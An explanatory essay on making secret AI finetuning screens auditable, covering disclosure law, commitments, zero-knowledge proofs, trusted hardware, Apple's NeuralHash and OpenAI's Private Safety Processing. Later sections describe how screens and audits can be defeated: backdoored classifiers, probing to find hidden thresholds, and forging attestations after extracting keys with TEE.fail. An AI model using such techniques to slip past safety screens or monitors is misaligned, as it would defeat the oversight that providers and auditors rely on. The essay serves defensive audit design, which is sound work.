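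The remaining objection is that auditors see what the company chooses to show them. This was true of the October review, for which METR read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. Abdullahi (2026) later reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use the company's internal systems much as its staff do. That makes selective disclosure harder, because auditors can look for evidence nobody has prepared for them. Anthropic still decides whether the access continues and what METR may publish.

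Even with better access, auditors must still interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and argues that we can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgement. Most of the five questions are easier to answer for finetuning screens, because an auditor can check the records to see whether a provider applied its rule or changed it. But Cotra's concern applies to the detection rate, which depends on the attacks the auditor chose. So an auditor who keeps the rule secret should still publish how many attacks the testers tried, what they knew about the detector and how much effort they were allowed.

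### What the law requires in December 2026

The four legal sources that come closest to requiring some of this disclosure all let companies keep secrets from the public. They differ mainly in who else can see those secrets.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these companies must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information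 for five years.

Martinez notes in a law review article that the permission to redact covers only published documents. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain those reports through California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can therefore receive information that customers never see.

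SB 53 has little bearing on finetuning screens. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A company might manage such a risk partly by screening for help with biological weapons, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages the risk. Most of what Microsoft screens for, such as hateful or sexual content, is outside the law. The law requires a company to keep the passages it removes from published documents, but not its screening logs or rejected files. It also doesn't entitle business customers to learn why a job failed. For OpenAI's models on Azure, the law's duties fall mainly on OpenAI as the developer, although Microsoft runs the screen.

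New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its redaction rules, as the law firm Davis Polk describes them, are nearly the same as California's, including the five years of record-keeping. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and, like California's law, gives finetuning customers no right to an explanation.

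New York came close to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version of the act that required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted summary of the findings and submit it to the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has no such requirement. Even with that requirement, the auditor would have checked the company's safety protocols, which might include little about a finetuning screen.

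Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, they report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary can leave out anything that would undermine safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

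Of the four, the code comes closest to covering finetuning screens, because it gives finetuning attacks as an example of what a model's safety measures should withstand. A company that relies on a screen to stop these attacks would have reason to explain it to the AI Office, but could leave the thresholds and test prompts out of the public summary. Customers again gain little. The AI Act separately entitles businesses that build a model into their own products to technical documentation, but that documentation covers the model's abilities and limits, not why a training job failed.

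The EU's Court of Justice has gone further for individuals. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The German legal blog datenschutz notizen explains that the information must relate to the person's own case and may include how different data would have changed the result.

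Austrian law generally denied people this information if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a country can't have such a general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

The ruling rests on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which protects people, not companies, so most business customers of a finetuning service can't rely on it. Even an individual customer would have difficulty, because a screen normally judges a training file, not the person who submitted it. The strongest claim might come from a self-employed developer whose account a provider automatically suspended based on personal data, if losing the account seriously harmed their work. Everyone else would need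 a contract with the provider that gives them the right to an explanation or to an independent review of the hidden rule.

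## Proving that a hidden rule was applied

A contract can require a provider to apply the same screening rule to everyone, but customers who can't read the rule have to trust the provider or its auditor to say whether it did. Cryptography can replace part of this trust with a proof that anyone can check. The provider can use it to show that it fixed a rule on a certain date and followed it afterwards, without publishing the rule.

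### Commitments, proofs and sealed hardware

A provider can commit to a document without revealing it by publishing the document's fingerprint. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the document or find a different document with the same fingerprint. When the provider later shows the document to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If the provider has altered a single digit, the two won't match.

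A fingerprint of the document alone would not hide a threshold, though. If the document reads "reject above 0.72" and attackers know everything but the number, they can compute the fingerprint for each of the 100 thresholds from 0.00 to 0.99 and see which one matches. The provider prevents this by adding a random 128-bit number to the document before hashing it. This number acts as a key, which an attacker would have to guess along with the threshold.

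A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In a common classroom example, Alice has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. She wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ without revealing which ball is which. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

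A provider can also prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing all the inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use a kind of proof which shows that someone computed a function $F(x, w)$ correctly, where $x$ is public and only the prover knows $w$. For a finetuning screen, $x$ could be the customer's file, the verdict and the provider's commitment, while $w$ would be the classifier's weights and the threshold. The customer can check such a proof without sending the provider any questions.

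Trusted hardware is a processor that shields a program and its data while the program runs. The page *private ai clouds are the future of inference* defines the aim as keeping data inaccessible even to a provider with full administrative control of the servers. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded. The signing key can be traced to the manufacturer.

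Suppose an auditor has 200 test prompts, the provider has a model, and each wants to keep theirs secret. They agree on a small test program and read its code. Each then encrypts their part and sends it to a chip that attests to running exactly that program. The chip releases only the failure rate. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called "attestable audits", in 2025 and built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. Trusted hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip.

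### An audit scheme, step by step

A finetuning provider could build a workable audit from commitments alone:

1. The provider writes down the complete rule: the policy text, the code, the classifier's weights, the threshold, the pool of test prompts and the date from which the rule applies. Before that date, it publishes a commitment to the rule.
2. For every job, it writes a log entry with the job number, the time, the version of the rule, fingerprints of the file and the finished model, the scores and the verdict. It gives the customer a commitment to this entry as a receipt.
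3. Each night, it combines the day's entries into one published value, along with the number of entries.
4. At the end of the quarter, the auditor and the provider each commit to a random number, then reveal it. The sum of the two numbers determines which jobs the auditor will check.
5. The provider opens the log entries for those jobs and gives the auditor the rule and the stored files. The auditor checks everything against the published values, reruns the rule and compares the verdicts.
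6. The auditor publishes how many decisions they checked and how many departed from the rule.

In step 3, the provider hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. With 1,000 entries, the provider needs only ten further hashes to prove that a particular entry was among them, and the other entries stay hidden. In step 4, neither side can influence the sample if the other chose its number honestly.

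The provider must commit to exactly one rule at a time. Otherwise it could publish 50 commitments to 50 different thresholds and later open whichever one suited it.

If a share $f$ of decisions departed from the rule, a random sample of $n$ decisions contains none of these departures with probability $(1-f)^n$. With 300 decisions and a 1% departure rate, that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, which gives the 95% chance of detection mentioned earlier. The sample size for 95% is roughly $3/f$, so rarer departures require much larger samples. At a 0.1% departure rate, the auditor needs 2,995 decisions.

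Even a few departures from the rule can be serious. Suppose that in the invented month of 1,000 jobs, the provider rejected three files from a competitor although they scored below the threshold. A random sample of 300 jobs has only a 66% chance of including at least one of the three. If the auditor instead checked all 63 of the month's rejections, they would find all three and could use the other 237 checks on accepted jobs.

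An auditor could make the same comparisons with ordinary records, but commitments matter when a provider is willing to rewrite its records after a dispute begins. Suppose a provider's threshold is 0.8 and it rejects a file that scored 0.75. If the customer complains, the provider could claim that the threshold had always been 0.7 and alter a few log entries to match. A commitment would require it to reveal the original document, which gives the threshold as 0.8.

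In a 2017 law review article, *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that automated decisions should have "procedural regularity", meaning that an authority fixes its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect and then applies it to everyone. They proposed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs as evidence of this, and used the lottery for American immigrant visas as an example. Lottery entrants mostly want to know that the draw followed the announced procedure, but finetuning customers also want the rule to recognise harmless data, which is a separate question.

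### A proof for every decision

If the provider issued a zero-knowledge proof with each verdict, customers could check their own cases and the provider wouldn't have to show the rule to anyone. A check of the proof would also reveal a departure from the rule in any job, whereas an auditor would catch it only if that job was in the sample.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system for such proofs called ZkAudit. A model's developer first publishes commitments to the training data and the weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask for any calculation on the hidden data or model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The researchers tested the system on an image classifier and a small film recommender, and estimated the cost from computing time and cloud prices.

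| What the audit checked | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| How highly the system ranked a given film, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyrighted one | $108 |
| How recommendations would change if the training had been different | $8,456 |

The last audit takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. For the image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. This suits customers, who would check proofs on ordinary computers while the provider did the slower work of generating them.

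To justify a verdict on a training file, the provider has to prove only that its classifier gave the file a certain score. Research on auditing AI has explored this kind of proof the most, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a single run of a finished model is much easier than proving training, because training is long, often random, and builds each step on the last.

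The image classifier is far smaller than a language model. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), two newer systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, have extended proofs to the kind of network that language models use. They are meant to catch services that secretly run a cheaper model than the one they advertise. A finetuning provider could do the same with its classifier. The developers of zkLLM reported in 2024 that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

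That figure allows a rough estimate for finetuning. Suppose a file has 1,000 examples, and the provider's classifier is a language model of that size which reads them one at a time. At 15 minutes each, the proofs take 250 hours, which costs $500 if a suitable processor is $2 an hour. If the finished model and the judge are also that size, testing on 200 prompts adds 100 hours and $200, because each prompt requires one proof for the reply and one for the judge's score. The total of $700 is almost six times the $120 that Egler and colleagues gave as the average cost of a finetuning job. Proofs for 1,000 jobs would cost $700,000, whereas an auditor who reruns 300 jobs without proofs spends about what the provider spent on screening them. A smaller classifier or better proof systems would reduce the cost of the proofs.

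The provider could save work by producing proofs only for verdicts that customers dispute. It would then have no proofs for harmful jobs that it wrongly accepted, since no customer disputes those.

Proofs also require changes to the screen. ZkAudit replaces a model's usual arithmetic with a version that rounds differently, which reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. A file close to the threshold could therefore pass under one version and fail under the other, so the provider would have to use the provable version for its real verdicts. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its parts), which could help an attacker build a substitute classifier.

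For most finetuning services, a sampled audit is better value than a proof at these prices. An auditor has to see the rule to measure the detection rate against informed attackers, so the provider would have to show it to someone even if it used proofs. Proofs make more sense for a small classifier or a list of known files, where the calculation is simple.

### Apple's list of forbidden photographs

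In August 2021, Apple announced the best-known plan to combine a hidden list with public checks. Apple wanted to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that American iPhone users uploaded to iCloud, without looking at their other photos.

Each phone would use a program called NeuralHash to compute a fingerprint of every photograph. NeuralHash was designed to give a picture the same fingerprint after resizing or slight editing. The phone would also hold a copy of the list, scrambled with a secret that only Apple knew, so the phone couldn't determine whether a photograph matched. It would attach an encrypted voucher to each upload, and Apple could read the contents of matching vouchers only after an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches.

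Apple didn't have to promise to respect the threshold, because the mathematics enforced it. In outline, the phone picks a random polynomial of degree 29,

$$P(x) = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_{29}x^{29},$$

and uses $a_0$ as the key to the vouchers' contents. Each voucher includes one point on the curve, which Apple can extract only if the photograph matches. Thirty points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, whereas 29 points are consistent with every possible key.

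Apple could publish this threshold with little risk. An offender who knew it might try to stay below 30 matches, but couldn't see which photographs matched. Apple chose the number to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion per year, on the cautious assumption that one innocent photograph in a million matches by mistake. If such mistakes are independent, even an account with five million innocent photographs has only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of reaching 30 matches.

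But people can create false matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's published software and made unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple's design already included a second fingerprint check on its servers, using an unpublished method, to filter out such images. That check, unlike the threshold, relied on attackers not knowing the method. Human reviewers would then look at whatever remained before Apple reported anyone.

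The list was the main point of dispute. Apple couldn't publish it in readable form, because offenders could have checked their collections against it. Critics feared that a government would press the company to add political images. Apple said it would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and would publish a hash of the scrambled list so that users could confirm their phones all had the same one. Such a hash, which is a commitment, would have stopped Apple from secretly giving one dissident a special list, but it couldn't show what was on the common list.

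Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three further checks for systems of this kind. Outside groups can certify that they approve the hidden list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it, and users eventually learn if one of their photographs matched by mistake. They describe these protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs. They also divide the criticism into distrust of the list and distrust of how the company runs the system, and concede that technology alone can't fully resolve either.

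By then Apple had postponed the plan (in September 2021) and dropped it (in December 2022). In a 2023 letter, an Apple executive wrote that scanning private photographs would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands for other kinds of surveillance. Better proofs would not have answered those objections, which applied even if Apple followed its rule.

A finetuning provider has an easier case to make, because customers deliberately send it their files and it can show its rule to an auditor. If it uses a list of known harmful files, it could adopt all three checks. For example, a child-safety organisation and a civil liberties group might both certify the list, and the provider could prove that the list doesn't include a public dataset of insults that researchers use to train moderation tools. A classifier is harder to certify because it has no list of entries to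 approve, and people can only check how it classifies the files they think to test.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has been designing a system that checks for misuse while hiding customers' data from its own staff. Some business customers have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explains that the existing checks for these customers look at one interaction at a time. They can therefore miss someone who probes the safeguards repeatedly or coordinates several accounts.

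OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions. The content either stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. If the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Customers can share the content if they want to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report such material.

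Customers can confirm where their stored data is and who holds the keys, and they can compare an alert with their own records to judge whether it was reasonable. They can't see what the software looks for or how much misuse it misses. The announcement also gave them no way to check that the signal OpenAI receives contains only a category and a severity, or that nobody can read the content while the software analyses it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the technical details weren't public when OpenAI announced the system, so no outsider could check its central claim.

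OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. A white paper can help outsiders find flaws in a design, but to know that OpenAI's servers follow it, they would also need something like an attestation of the running software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, argues that attestation and related tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version has a new fingerprint, and someone has to examine that version before its attestation can show that the servers follow the design.

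The industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia likewise thought the design was feasible and verification was the hard part, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia also pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information about earlier interactions. An auditor could usefully ask what the system stores and who can read it.

On 25 November, OpenAI began testing a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), it processes prompts in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. If this works as described, customers will have technical evidence that OpenAI can't read their prompts. That evidence would not show how well the prompts are screened, since a private screen can be as lax or erratic as any other.

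Private Safety Processing covers prompts and replies, so in a finetuning service it would suit monitoring finished models more than screening training files. A similar arrangement for training files would complicate the audit scheme above, because the provider would have no files for the auditor to rerun. The provider could keep only a fingerprint of each file and ask the customer for the file if the auditor sampled that job. The fingerprint would stop customers from substituting a cleaner version. Honest customers whose files were wrongly rejected would be glad to cooperate, but an attacker whose harmful job had passed would probably say the file was gone.

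### What a valid proof leaves open

A provider can prove that it applied its rule even if the rule is bad. Its classifier might catch only 10% of harmful jobs, or reject every file in Kashmiri, and each verdict could still come with a valid proof. The rule may also contain a deliberate loophole. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how someone who trains a classifier can build in a backdoor, so that a slight, secret change to an input reverses the verdict. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find this backdoor efficiently by testing the classifier's answers. A provider, or an employee who trained its classifier, could use one to approve favoured customers' jobs, and the log would still record that the rule had been applied every time. Similarly, ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone who manipulates the training data before the developer commits to it.

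Incomplete logs are a more ordinary danger. The nightly value fixes only the entries that the provider chose to include, so the auditor still needs customers' receipts to find missing jobs. If a provider omits 20 jobs and each affected customer has a 10% chance of checking their receipt against the log, the chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. But if the provider waived the screen for a favoured customer and left the job out of the log, the only outsider with a receipt would be that customer, who would have little reason to check it.

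An auditor could look for such jobs in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers, so that a separate facility can later recompute selected parts and compare the results. Traffic that matches no log entry would need an explanation. The operator has to choose how much traffic each hash covers. Covering less traffic per hash means storing more hashes but recomputing less for each check. With one hash a month, for example, there is almost nothing to store, but a single check means recomputing the whole month. This would be a lot of work for a finetuning provider to do just for its screening log.

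Trusted hardware is especially vulnerable in an audit because the provider under suspicion usually has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. The attacker attaches a device costing less than $1,000 to the server's memory. With an attestation key, a dishonest provider could sign an attestation for a program it wasn't running. An auditor could reduce this risk by insisting on hardware in a building that the provider doesn't control.

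Even a genuine attestation only identifies a program by its fingerprint. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's private AI service because the code is closed and Google provides no copy of the program to inspect. For a secret screen, the auditor would have to read the code, so customers would again depend on the auditor's word.

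The audit can also leak the rule it is meant to protect. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but that statement may itself give away something about the rule. A proof that a file scored above the hidden threshold reveals only what the customer already learned from the rejection. If the provider also proved that the score was within 0.05 of the threshold, that hint could speed up an attacker's search. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an outsider could in principle request a ZkAudit computation that outputs the training data itself, and that the developer may decline such a request. A provider must therefore decide in advance which questions it will answer, and count the answers towards each customer's leakage budget.

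Opened records can also reveal the rule's threshold. If an auditor published 300 sampled scores with their verdicts, anyone could place the threshold between the highest accepted score and the lowest rejected one. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap would be less than 0.01 wide on average. The auditor should therefore keep the individual scores private and publish only the number of checks and the number of departures from the rule.

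If the provider publishes a new commitment only when it changes the rule, attackers learn of the change immediately and know to probe again. The provider can avoid this by publishing a new commitment every Monday, whether or not the rule has changed. Each commitment includes a new random number, so attackers can't tell whether two commitments are to the same rule.
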